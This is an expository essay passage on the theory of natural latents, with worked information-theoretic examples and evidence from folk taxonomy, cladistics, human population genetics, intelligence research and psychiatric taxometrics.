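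The median is a crude substitute for the bias, but the exact bias isn't redundant, because no finite batch of flips can determine every decimal place. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore treats the bias of a die as a natural latent only "to reasonable precision". Two batches of 1,000 rolls will usually agree on a suitably rounded estimate.

Temperature is a better example of a natural latent because a gas contains so many molecules. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. A cubic millimetre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules. Estimating temperature from the energies of N molecules gives a relative error of about √(2/(3N)), which here is about five parts in a billion, or a couple of millionths of a degree. Either chunk therefore determines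 the temperature to any precision people are likely to need. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about X₂ from X₁, because chaotic collisions have wiped out any detailed connection between them.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as an example where we should expect a natural latent, not as a derivation from the laws of physics. The example also assumes that the observers are uncertain only about temperature. If they also didn't know how much gas was in the container, both chunks would reveal the gas's density, so the natural latent would have to include density too.

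Before 2025, Wentworth and Lorell mostly used a weaker kind of redundancy, which requires only that X₁ and X₂ give the same information about the latent variable, even if neither determines it. They call latent variables that meet this weaker requirement "stochastic" natural latents and those that meet the stronger one "deterministic". In their account of the 2025 paper, they say the stochastic version gave much less satisfying guarantees, with an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything.

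Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that nothing is lost by requiring deterministic natural latents, the stronger kind. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") presented a proof in August 2025 that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists approximately, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. Alfred and Jeremy describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* how they spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found a fatal flaw in one step. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it, but a year later they added a note to the original post announcing a new proof.

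The theorem about Alice and Bob holds whether or not this result does, but the result affects how often we should expect to find deterministic natural latents, and therefore how often the theorem applies.

### Why one correlation is not enough

Two features can be strongly correlated without revealing a category that any observer would share, as a variation on the birds of the north island shows. Suppose that half the birds have the hormone, which is hidden from observers, and that each feature fails to match it in 10% of birds, independently of the other features. A bird with the hormone is then bright with probability 0.9 and loud with probability 0.9.

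Let X₁ be a bird's colour and X₂ its call. The two match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of birds, and they share about 0.32 bits of information. The hormone mediates exactly, because it accounts for the whole correlation. But if we see only the colour, we still have a 10% chance of being wrong about the hormone, so the redundancy error is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits

Twice that is 0.938 bits. Since there is only one bit to know about the hormone, the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

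The trouble here is not just that the bound is loose. Bob could sort the birds by colour alone, which mediates trivially, and his categories would then leave the full 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the hormone. There are also endless possibilities between his categories and Alice's. Suppose a hidden bit disagrees with colour in a fraction a of birds and with the call in a fraction b. Every choice for which

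(1 − 2a)(1 − 2b) = 0.64

predicts exactly the same mixture of colours and calls. Alice's hormone has a = b = 0.1, and Bob's colour has a = 0 and b = 0.18. A third observer might use a = 0.05 and b ≈ 0.144. Nobody who records only colour and call can tell which of them is right, however many birds they catch. This is the problem of endlessly many blends that Jenner and colleagues raised about the gear.

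No other variable is an exact natural latent either. Bright birds are sometimes quiet and dull birds are sometimes loud, so all four combinations of colour and call occur. A variable that can be determined with certainty from colour alone, and also from call alone, must therefore be the same for every bird, such as "this is a bird". Such a variable is redundant, but it explains none of the 0.32 bits of correlation between colour and call.

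Suppose instead that the observers record more features, so that X₁ is the colour and four other features, and X₂ is the call and another four, all of them noisy copies of the hormone. A majority vote among the five features in either X₁ or X₂ is wrong about the hormone in fewer than 1% of birds.

The redundancy error is about 0.043 bits, averaged over the ways the vote can split. The five features are unanimous in about 59% of birds, which leaves almost no uncertainty. They split four to one in about 33%, which leaves 0.015 bits. In the other 8% they split three to two. Two features on each side cancel out, so the vote is only as informative as a single feature and leaves 0.469 bits.

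| Features in each group | Redundancy error (bits) | Bound on remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.086 |
| 7 | 0.014 | 0.028 |

With five features in each group, what Bob does matters little to Alice. Even if he only memorises his first five features, that list leaves at most 0.043 bits of uncertainty about the hormone. Wentworth and Lorell group die rolls for a similar reason. They divide 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500, because each batch gives a good estimate of the die's bias and their bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows.

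But extra features only help if they have a common source. Suppose instead that there are five unrelated hormones, and that each affects one feature in X₁ and one in X₂. Each group still has five features, and the two features affected by each hormone still match in 82% of birds. The groups are now more strongly correlated, sharing about 1.6 bits of information, whereas with a single hormone they could never share more than one. But the redundancy error for the five hormones together is 5 × 0.469, or about 2.3 bits, so they are much further from being a natural latent than the single hormone was.

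This gives a mathematical basis to Mill's requirement that the members of a Kind share a great many properties, none derivable from the others. If a single hidden type underlies those properties, it can be inferred from each of several separate groups of them, and any observer whose latent variable accounts for the connection between the groups will have the type in their model. This is not guaranteed if the properties go together only in pairs, even if there are many of them.

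So far the latent variable has been the type of one bird, but natural latents can also describe what a whole type is like. In an earlier post, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* has a similar example, in which someone who doesn't know that pencils usually have a graphite core can learn this from many different pencils and then apply it to many others. In these examples, the observations are separate objects rather than features of one object. A single dog may be unusual, so a large sample of dogs is likely to be a better observation, just as 500 rolls are better than one.

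Mediation and redundancy depend only on probabilities, not distances, so changing units doesn't change any error in the table. But someone still has to choose which features to record and how to divide them between X₁ and X₂, and the theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree on that division.

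## What the proofs assume

If Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide their observations, the problem of choosing features may remain. Wentworth had already discussed a similar worry with Zack Davis in the comments on Davis's essay about bleggs and rubes.

Davis began with his own view that people pick the features they want to predict and then run a neutral clustering method on them. Dolphins cluster with fish on some features and with other mammals on different ones, and he saw no contradiction in that. A fake promotion to "Vice President of Sorting" changes only the title on the person's business card. That feature doesn't correlate with any others, so nobody has a reason to care about it.

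He was less sure about his distance measure, squared error, which puts 2 much closer to 3 than to 12342. If only parity counts, 2 is closer to 12342, because both are even, so the result depends on which feature is compared. Davis wondered whether the choice of distance measure was as harmless as the choice of logarithm base in the definition of entropy, which only sets the units. Perhaps a deeper theorem about conditional independence would show that it was.

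Wentworth thought this was basically right. In his view, points belong in a cluster because they are independent of one another once we know a summary of the cluster. If the cluster follows a bell curve, the summary is its mean and variance. Once we know the average wing length of a species and how much it varies, we learn nothing more about one bird's wings by measuring another's.

Davis could see how a mind might find such a summary for a list of points like (6.94, 3.96) and (1.44, −2.83). He still wanted to know where the pairs of numbers came from, since a camera supplies only a huge list of pixel values. Wentworth replied that, roughly, a mind looks for summaries that make the pixels conditionally independent and uses those summaries as its features. It then does the same with those features, and so on. On this account, the structure of the data determines the features.

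Another commenter suspected that minds also start with built-in rules about what to look for. He mentioned pi-GAN, a system that can learn three-dimensional scenes from flat pictures only because its designers built in the assumption that pictures come from such scenes.

### How to divide four bits

A small example shows what Wentworth's answer leaves out. Suppose Alice and Bob observe four bits. The first two both record the same hidden coin flip, and each of the other two is a separate coin flip.

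If X₁ is bits 1 and 3, and X₂ is bits 2 and 4, the hidden flip is an exact natural latent, because either half reveals it and the halves are independent once we know it. But if X₁ is bits 1 and 2, and X₂ is bits 3 and 4, the halves are already independent. A constant then mediates between them, so every redundant variable must be constant too. Bob can therefore meet all the theorem's conditions with a latent variable that contains no information about the hidden flip. He still predicts that bits 1 and 2 will match, but the theorem doesn't require him to have a concept of why they match.

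If we treat each bit as a separate observation, there is no exact natural latent. Only a constant can be determined from each bit alone, and a constant doesn't explain why the first two bits match.

Changing the units affects none of this, so Davis and Wentworth were right that the distance measure is a side issue here. But the division of the observations now plays much of the role that the distance measure played before.

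Recording the same information in another form can also create a natural latent. In the four-bird rectangle, wing length and mass are independent, so the only natural latent between them is a constant. If an observer records size and build instead, whether the wing and mass scores match is an exact natural latent. The scores match when size is 0 or 2, or equivalently when build is 0, so either measurement alone is enough to tell. Once we know whether the scores match, size and build are independent.

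Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separated in space or time, although their theorem doesn't require it. Such separation would be a principled way to choose a division, because physical influences between two places have to pass through whatever lies between them. It would work for two patches of a gear, which are separate places for any observer, but not for the size and build of one bird.

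Information that exists in many copies is also hard to confine to one half of a division. If we toss a coin to decide which half each of the four bits goes into, the two copies end up in the same half with probability 1/2. With ten copies, the probability that all ten do is 1/512. A gear's rotation speed is present in every patch of its metal, so almost any division into two large pieces should leave it in both. The choice of division matters much more for a quantity that affects only a few features.

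Even if we divide things by location, we still have to decide how big the pieces are. An estimate of temperature from ten gas molecules would typically be off by about 26%, so temperature isn't a natural latent between pieces that small.

Choosing X₂ also resembles choosing a purpose, since a summary of X₁ has to keep whatever helps predict X₂ and can discard the rest. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, makes the purpose explicit by defining an abstraction as a small set of summaries that answer a chosen set of questions. The abstraction's error is the average gap between the true answers and the answers we would give from the summaries alone. The mass, position and velocity of a weight moving along a frictionless plane answer questions about its motion very well, but not questions about its temperature. Millidge expects some abstractions to answer so many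 different questions that they count as objective, but offers only an informal argument for this.

### When two observers almost agree

No two people make exactly the same predictions about everything, and even when their predictions are close, their natural latents can be far apart. Wentworth published an example in June 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

Suppose a message X₁ of a million random bits is sent through a channel and received as X₂. If the channel works, X₂ is identical to X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is a million random bits unrelated to X₁. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken. Bob gives the same probability to its working.

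For Alice, the whole message is very nearly a natural latent. Knowing it makes X₁ and X₂ independent, and X₂ almost always reveals it. Her redundancy error is about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is very nearly a natural latent, with a mediation error of about the same size. Both approximations are very close, but Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

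The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Longer messages and smaller probabilities can make both latent variables as close to natural as one likes, while the gap between them grows exponentially with the divergence. This rules out the general guarantee that Wentworth and Lorell wanted.

It is hard to accept that Alice and Bob almost agree, though, because one is practically certain that the received message will match the one sent, and the other is practically certain that it won't. If we measure disagreement by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, they are about as far apart as possible. So distance does matter, but it is the distance between sets of predictions rather than between objects.

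Switching to that second measure doesn't remove the problem. Suppose Alice is certain that the channel is broken, and Bob gives it a 1% chance of working. The probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most one percentage point. But in Bob's model the two messages share about 10,000 bits of information, because there is a 1% chance that they share a million. A constant is therefore a perfect natural latent in Alice's model, but in Bob's it fails to account for those 10,000 bits.

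Some readers doubted that natural latents should survive such small changes. One imagined a short paper reporting an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain. The paper might contain little information, but it ought to change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. Another pointed out that people who are unsure which of two theories is true usually keep both, each with its own concepts. I think that is the best reply to the counterexample. If Alice and Bob both have the concepts of a working channel and a broken one, they disagree only about which applies. They would also settle that disagreement quickly, because after 60 bits in a row had arrived correctly, Bob would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the channel worked.

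But this reply adds a requirement that the theorem doesn't have, which is to keep the two hypotheses apart. The theorem covers any latent variable that meets its conditions, so a repair has to specify which latent variables to use.

In July 2024, Wentworth added a partial fix that builds the latent variable by redrawing each observation from the others, as in his 2022 post. Alice's new variable nearly always contains the message and Bob's nearly always contains noise, so the two still differ by about a million bits. But Alice and Bob now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what they could infer about X₁ and X₂ from any given value of the variable. Wentworth proved a general bound of this sort but called it mediocre, because it gets worse as the number of observations grows.

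*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* takes another approach, motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. Its theorem is that if a latent variable is approximately natural over a mixture of several distributions, and stays so when the proportions of the mixture change, then it is approximately natural over each distribution separately. Neither latent variable in the channel example meets this condition. The message stops being redundant if a broken channel becomes more likely, and the constant stops mediating if a working one becomes more likely.

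In the discussion of their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that the theorems still "aren't always robust" when two observers agree only approximately. They said a version based on the lengths of computer programs does better, but a commenter objected that both observers still see the same data in that version.

This matters for the hope of translating between the concepts of people and AI systems. One reader suggested that if a very capable system predicted some part of the world only slightly better than people do, its concepts there would have to map roughly onto theirs. That conclusion requires a theorem about approximate agreement, and the channel example shows that such a theorem can't hold for every natural latent when agreement is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

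### Latent variables that leave something out

The theorem also requires Bob's latent variable to explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. This only has to hold under Bob's own model, as a reader of the paper noticed and Wentworth and Lorell confirmed.

This condition is hard for a mind with limited capacity to meet. If Bob uses a constant in the helpful division of the four bits, he leaves one bit of the connection unexplained, which is enough to miss the hidden flip completely. The bound on his uncertainty about Alice's concept grows with every bit he leaves unexplained, so it soon becomes useless. A hawk that tracks only feathers and movement probably leaves out most of what connects one part of a forest to another, so the theorem guarantees very little about which concepts a hawk has.

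The observations may not identify a latent variable, even if it explains every correlation. Psychologists often explain correlated test scores by positing a hidden factor, such as verbal ability. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) examines why the data don't determine the values of such a factor, even when researchers know how many factors there are and have ruled out simple rotations of them.

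To see why, we can split a single factor into the part that the test scores predict and a remainder that they don't. Reversing the sign of the remainder gives another factor that explains the correlations equally well. When the scores predict a fraction R of the factor's variance, the correlation between the two versions is 2R − 1. If each test shares half its variance with the factor, three tests give an R of 0.75 and a correlation of only 0.5 between the two versions. Nine tests give an R of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8. More tests help here for the same reason that more features helped with the northern birds.

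### Whether a natural latent exists

All this assumes that Alice has a natural latent, but the theorem doesn't prove that one exists, and exact ones are rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of a fair bit X₁ and a copy X₂, where 1% of the time a new coin flip replaces the copy. The two share 0.955 bits of information, but they have no exact natural latent, for the same reason that the northern birds' colour and call had none.

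A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, works out how small the errors can be. It uses the weaker, stochastic kind of redundancy, so the redundancy error for X₁ is how much X₂ would add to what X₁ already tells us about the latent variable, and vice versa. For any latent variable Λ, the two redundancy errors add up to

I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The first term is all the information the latent variable Λ contains about the observations, the second is the information the observations share, and the last is the mediation error. If the mediation error is zero, any information in Λ beyond what the observations share must appear as redundancy error.

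When X₁ and X₂ follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, at least one redundancy error of a perfect mediator is ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits or more. This minimum is 0.42 bits when ρ is 0.8. It rises towards half a bit as the observations become more alike, but drops to zero if they are identical.

For example, Alice and Bob might each see an equally long run of rolls of a die whose bias is unknown. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. This gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however many rolls she has already seen.

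The redundancy error shrinks if we allow the latent variable to leave a little of the shared information unexplained. With ρ at 0.8, the observations share about 0.74 bits, and leaving 0.05 of those unexplained reduces the smallest possible redundancy error from 0.42 to 0.26 bits. But we can't get both the redundancy error and the unexplained information below about 0.16 bits. As ρ approaches 1, that limit rises to about 0.2 bits.

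*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* concludes that two observers with different views "never hold exactly the same concept". This is fair for continuous quantities, though the difference may be small in practice. When ρ is 0.999, the observations share about 4.5 bits, and the missing half bit concerns only the finest detail of the estimate.

The conclusion is too strong for categories. The hormone in the northern birds is either present or absent, and with seven features in each group, the mediation error was zero and the redundancy error was 0.014 bits, far below the minimum for bell curves. The post suggests that the larger error with bell curves may be part of the reason minds and genetic codes use discrete symbols. Natural latents should therefore be easiest to find where objects come in sharply different types and each type leaves many separate traces.

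### What critics said and what has changed

In their 2023 review, Jenner, Lang and Chan had already objected that Wentworth's definitions depend on which variables one starts with. They also objected that his theorems concerned infinite limits, although the arguments built on them were about finite systems, and that he had no proof of convergence. They wanted more precision and more experiments.

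Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who had developed a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was also disappointed. He explained the idea's appeal using the example of a box of gas. Calculating one particle's velocity far in the future requires nearly perfect knowledge of every particle. Anyone who knows much less, however intelligent, can do no better than use the average energy. The hope is that trees and windows are a little like energy, and that any mind without nearly perfect knowledge would find the same summaries useful.

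Soares questioned Wentworth at length and concluded that the mathematics didn't support this hope. The theorem about information that survives repeated redrawing required infinitely many variables. He also found a case in which mutual information in larger and larger finite systems didn't converge to its value in the infinite system. Since the world contains only finitely many windows, he couldn't see what the theorem implied about them.

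Soares also worried about circularity. If the concept of a window is whatever we can infer about one window from all the others, we must already know which things are windows. He also objected to the use of another theorem, which describes the form a distribution must take if a small summary captures everything relevant in a large body of data. He thought the hard part was showing that such a summary exists.

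Wentworth and Lorell have since answered the complaint about infinity. When they introduced natural latents, they said the framework "handles approximation well", which they called a major piece that had been missing. The 2025 theorem needs no infinite limits and makes the convergence claim a precise result for observers who meet its conditions.

The objection about variables still stands, because the 2025 paper doesn't show that different minds would choose the same division. Soares's worry about windows is a version of the same problem. Somebody has to sort dogs from other animals before anyone can treat individual dogs as observations.

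His question about existence has only partial answers. There are good reasons to expect approximate natural latents in gases and dice, and the 2026 results on bell curves show how good such latents can be. There is no comparable derivation for trees or windows. Sam Eisenstat's alternative theory, condensation, also tries to explain when concepts can be objective. According to *A summary of condensation*, this theory must also make certain assumptions about two agents' models to predict which latent variables the agents will share.

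Wentworth and Lorell said in 2025 that anyone trying to apply their results directly to large language models was probably "very deeply confused". They planned to finish much more of the theory before putting it into practice.

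## Evidence from biology and psychology

The theorems don't show that birds or trees are natural latents, but biologists can at least check whether people who learned about birds separately sort them the same way. In 1928, the German ornithologist Ernst Mayr went to New Guinea's Arfak Mountains to collect birds. The local men were hunters, and some offered him their services, according to Natural History's *A Tenderfoot Explorer in New Guinea*. Mayr later reported that the local men had 136 names for the 137 species he recognised, with two drab warblers sharing a name. He took this as strong evidence that biologists hadn't made species up.

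The hunters and Mayr hadn't learned their categories from each other, so shared teaching can't explain why they agreed. But they had the same kind of eyes, and both had reason to tell one bird from another. The birds also came from a single region, and species that live in the same forest usually have clear gaps between them, while populations that replace one another across a continent often grade into one another, like Buckner's gulls.

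Ethnobiologists, who study how communities name and use living things, have since made many such comparisons, with less tidy results. In *Ethnotaxonomy of birds by the inhabitants of Pedra Branca Village*, Brazilian villagers gave 139 names for 117 species of wild birds, so some species must have had more than one name. In *Wild plant folk nomenclature of the Mongol herdsmen*, 78 plant names (53%) each matched a single species, subspecies or variety. The match was weaker in *Folk taxonomy and indigenous names for frogs in Zululand, South Africa*, where only three of nine single-word Zulu names for frogs corresponded exactly to a scientific group, and each of the others covered several genera or families.

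How well names match species also depends on the size of the area studied. *The "Hidden Diversity" of Medicinal Plants in Northeastern Brazil* traced 165 plant names from local markets. Across the whole north-east, only 41 of them (25%) referred to a single species, and "quebra-pedra" covered nine. Within the state of Pernambuco, 89 of 138 names (64%) referred to a single species. Part of this difference probably reflects words rather than concepts. British and American people use "robin" for different birds, for example, but neither group thinks the two birds are the same.

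People's needs also affect how they categorize. *Can Community Members Identify Tropical Tree Species* notes that folk categories are generally about as broad as a scientific genus, but that people often split plants of great cultural importance into many kinds. *Bird conservation status and cultural values in Indigenous Mexican communities* warns against reading a single "natural" scheme into categories that are often fuzzy in practice.

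I think the best evidence that the Arfak hunters' categories are real is which birds breed with each other, which we can observe without comparing feathers. In 1942, Mayr defined a species as a group of populations that can breed with one another but not with other groups. Separate species rarely exchange genes, so their differences in song, plumage and skeleton don't get mixed together in each generation. The features therefore stay correlated, and someone who has seen only the feathers can expect differences in the bones. This breeding criterion works less well for plants that hybridise freely, and not at all for organisms that reproduce without sex.

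### Overall similarity or common descent

In the 1960s, biologists began to argue about whether correlated attributes were enough to group species into larger categories. In *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963), Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath proposed recording as many features of each organism as possible, giving every feature equal weight, and letting a computer group the organisms by overall similarity. They hoped to take personal judgement out of classification. The rival approach, cladistics, goes back to the entomologist Willi Hennig. Cladists group species by descent, so a proper group consists of an ancestor and all its descendants.

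Suppose we score a lizard, a crocodile and a sparrow on eight features that their common ancestor lacked. The crocodile and the sparrow share two of them, such as a four-chambered heart. Only the sparrow has the other six, such as feathers and a beak, and the lizard has none of the eight. The crocodile differs from the lizard on two features and from the sparrow on six, so grouping by overall similarity puts the crocodile with the lizard.

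Cladists group species only by the new features they share. Crocodiles and birds share two such features, which suggests that they had a common ancestor that wasn't also an ancestor of lizards. Feathers aren't evidence against this, because they could have evolved in the bird line after it split from the crocodile line.

Sokal and Sneath's method still relied on judgement, since somebody had to choose the features, the distance measure and the clustering method. They expected these choices to matter less as the number of features grew, because any large set of features should give similar groups. But taxonomists who classified the same insects once from their larvae and once from the adults often got different groups. A caterpillar and the butterfly it turns into have the same ancestors, so a classification by descent has to be the same for both.

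A tree of descent built from some features also predicts others. In 1982, David Penny and colleagues built separate trees for eleven species from each of five proteins. There are more than 34 million ways to join eleven species in a tree, so five unrelated trees would have had little in common, but these were very similar. DNA has also confirmed that birds are the crocodiles' closest living relatives.

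Cladists still rely on similarities as evidence, and these can mislead them when unrelated species evolve the same feature, as sharks and dolphins did with their streamlined bodies. Their advantage is that the branching happened in only one way, whatever weights a biologist gives to feathers and hearts. (Bacteria are harder, since they also pass genes sideways to unrelated bacteria.)

This success complicates the claim that natural abstractions match human concepts. The everyday categories "fish" and "reptile" are not complete branches of the evolutionary tree, because land vertebrates descended from fish and birds descended from reptiles. Mayr himself thought a classification should also reflect how much a lineage had changed, and he wanted to keep crocodiles with the other reptiles. The everyday category "fish" also remains useful in cooking.

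### Human genetic clusters

People from different populations have children together, so we should expect much weaker divisions within our species than between species of birds. In *Genetic Structure of Human Populations* (2002), Rosenberg, Pritchard and colleagues studied 1,056 people from 52 populations, using 377 genetic markers. Differences between people in the same population accounted for 93–95% of the genetic variation, and differences between major groups for only 3–5%. Richard Lewontin found a similar result thirty years earlier with 17 blood groups and enzymes. *Diversity and its causes* gives his figures as 85.4% within populations and 6.3% between the "races" he compared.

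Rosenberg and colleagues then ran a program called STRUCTURE on the genetic data, without including where anyone came from. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the program estimates how common each genetic variant is in each cluster and what fraction of each person's ancestry comes from each cluster. Roughly, it looks for clusters within which the markers are independent of one another, as the features in Davis's factory are once we know an object's type.

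When the analysis used six clusters, five corresponded to geographic regions. Africa, East Asia, Oceania and the Americas each had one, and the fifth covered Europe together with the Middle East and Central and South Asia. The sixth largely separated the Kalash, an isolated population in Pakistan. Some people from places near the boundaries between regions had ancestry in the clusters on both sides.

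A program can sort people well even though the groups differ so little because, as with the northern birds' hormone, many weak traces of the same thing add up to a reliable one. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 55% in one group and 45% in another of the same size. The difference between the groups accounts for only 1% of the variation at that marker, and a guess based on that marker alone would be right 55% of the time. A guess based on the majority of 100 unrelated markers like this would be right about 84% of the time, and with 1,000 markers it would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

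Researchers may be able to guess where someone's ancestors lived even if there are no gaps between groups. If genes changed gradually along a road and researchers sampled only the villages at the two ends, they would find two clusters. In 2004, David Serre and Svante Pääbo argued that human variation consists of clines, gradual changes in how common a variant is from place to place, and that uneven sampling had produced the clusters. When they used more evenly spread samples, people fell less neatly into clusters. They analysed samples of 89 and 90 people, with 20 markers each, and another of 261 people spread equally over the 52 original populations.

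Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues (2005), in *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design on the Inference*, replied that Serre and Pääbo had changed several things at once. They had used a more even sample, but they had also used fewer people and assumed that the frequencies of variants in different clusters were unrelated. The original study had assumed that these frequencies were correlated because all human populations share ancestors.

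To separate these effects, Rosenberg and colleagues ran STRUCTURE 367,220 times on data from up to 1,048 people and 993 markers. They scored each run for "clusteredness", which is 1 if each person belongs entirely to a single cluster and 0 if each person belongs equally to all of them. With the other settings fixed, the number of people explained on average 51% of the variation in clusteredness, the number of markers 45%, and the geographic spread of the sample only 4.5%. Less evenly spread samples usually came out slightly less clustered, the opposite of what Serre and Pääbo had predicted. But Serre and Pääbo were right that the assumption about frequencies mattered a good deal.

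This is good evidence that uneven sampling within the collection didn't create the clusters. The most even sets of 100 people were about as evenly spread as some random sets of points on land. But everyone in them came from the same 53 populations, so the test couldn't show how people from the places in between would have clustered.

The 2005 paper looks for gaps more directly by comparing the genetic distance between two populations, F_st, with the distance a traveller would cover between them. Its best-fitting equation is

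F_st = 0.0032 + 0.0049D + 0.0153B

where D is the distance in thousands of kilometres, and B is 1 if the traveller has to cross an ocean, the Himalayas or the Sahara, and 0 otherwise. For two populations 4,000 km apart, this gives about 0.023 on the same side of a barrier and 0.038 on opposite sides. Crossing a barrier adds as much genetic distance as about 3,100 km of ordinary travel. Geographic distance alone explains 69.0% of the variation in F_st, and adding the barriers raises this to 72.9%.

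So human variation is mostly gradual, with small steps at barriers. The equation probably makes the steps look cleaner than they are, because it leaves out three populations that don't fit neatly. The Hazara and the Uygur fall evenly between the Eurasian and East Asian clusters and show no step, while the Kalash are genetically far from all the other populations.

The data also don't determine how many clusters there are. In the best-fitting run with the larger set of markers, the sixth cluster split the Americas in two instead of separating the Kalash. With three clusters, a cluster for East Asia replaced the one covering Europe, the Middle East and Central and South Asia in four runs out of ten.

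Griesemer and Barragán (2022), in *Re-situations of scientific knowledge*, describe the 2005 reply as a case for both clusters and clines. Migration is a plausible cause of both. As *Complex genetic patterns in human arise from a simple range-expansion model* explains, people spread out of Africa from about 100,000 years ago, and seas and mountains limited mixing between populations. Rosenberg and colleagues say their results don't support any particular concept of "biological race". They think clines are useful for reconstructing Europe's genetic history, and clusters for avoiding mistakes in medical genetics. For example, a variant can seem to cause a disease only because both are common in the same population.

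### One general ability or many

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by proposing that every score combines a general ability, now called g, with something specific to the test. Factor analysis uses the correlations between tests to estimate how strongly each one depends on g.

Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing two tests share, the correlation between them must be the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and memory at 0.48, and arithmetic and memory at 0.42. The square of vocabulary's loading is then

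0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

so its loading is 0.8, and the same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for memory. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that g accounts for, which here averages about 50%. That is typical of real tests, for which *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40–60%.

Three tests are a weak check on the model, because three loadings can fit most sets of three positive correlations. A fourth test is a better check. If the first three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and a puzzle test has a loading of 0.5, its correlations with them must be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Real correlations that come close to such a pattern are consistent with a single ability behind them, but they don't prove that there is one.

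Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that this doesn't follow. Suppose a mind contains 10,000 small processes that vary independently of one another, and a test score is the sum of the processes that the test uses. Vocabulary uses 6,400 of them and arithmetic uses 4,900. If each test draws its processes at random, the two will share about 3,136. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

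3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

If memory uses 3,600 processes and puzzles use 2,500, every other correlation is also exactly the same as before. Factor analysis would find the same g with the same loadings, even though no general ability causes this mind's scores.

In Thomson's model, g still describes the sum of all 10,000 processes, but that sum only summarizes them, as a country's average income summarizes what its people earn. If the scores follow a joint bell curve, Spearman's kind of mind and Thomson's produce the same probabilities, so checking the conditions for a natural latent could not distinguish them. Two observers with enough tests might therefore agree closely about g without knowing whether it is a single factor or the sum of thousands of processes.

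Predicting new attributes doesn't settle the question either. Scores on g predict school results, income and lifespan, so g does well by Mill's standard. But the sum of thousands of useful processes would probably predict them too.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that in Thomson's model the correlations between tests are essentially a measurement artefact. They would disappear if each test measured only the ability it was meant to measure, but such a test seems impossible to build.

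The mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by how abilities develop. A large vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, and good reasoning helps someone work out what new words mean. In a simplified version with two abilities, their final levels x₁ and x₂ satisfy

x₁ = K₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m x₁

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels each would reach alone, and m says how much they help each other. Solving these gives x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²), and the same for x₂ with K₁ and K₂ swapped. Even if K₁ and K₂ are independent, each final ability depends on both. If K₁ and K₂ vary equally between people, the correlation between the two abilities is 2m/(1 + m²). When m is 0.3, it is 0.55, almost the same as in the vocabulary and arithmetic example.

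The three models imply different effects of an intervention. In Spearman's model, training a skill specific to one test does not improve scores on the others, while raising g improves scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading. In Thomson's, training some processes improves scores on the tests that use them. In the mutualism example, training that raises K₁ by 1 eventually raises the first ability by 1.1 and the second by about 0.33, but the second gain takes time to appear.

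Rogier Kievit and colleagues followed nearly 800 people aged 14 to 25 and reported in 2017 that those with better vocabulary went on to gain more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, but the study was observational, so something else could have driven both gains. In training experiments, people who practise memory tasks get better at similar tasks but usually improve little at reasoning. A few weeks of practice may be too short to test an effect that builds up over a whole childhood.

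Education is a bigger intervention. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies with more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling adds one to five IQ points. This shows that scores can change, but school could be raising g or training many separate processes. To tell which, researchers would need to check whether tests with higher g loadings show larger gains.

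### Types and continua in mental disorders

Psychiatrists have a similar problem with diagnoses. People with depression might differ in kind from everyone else, or they might be at the far end of a continuum. The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric methods to find out which is true. They call a real type a "taxon".

One of these methods, MAXCOV, sorts people by one symptom and measures how strongly two other symptoms vary together at each level of the first. Suppose people are of two types, ill and well, and the symptoms are independent within each type. Nearly everyone with a very low score on the first symptom is well, so the other two symptoms are almost unrelated in that group. Where the types are mixed, someone who scores high on the second symptom is probably ill, and so probably scores high on the third.

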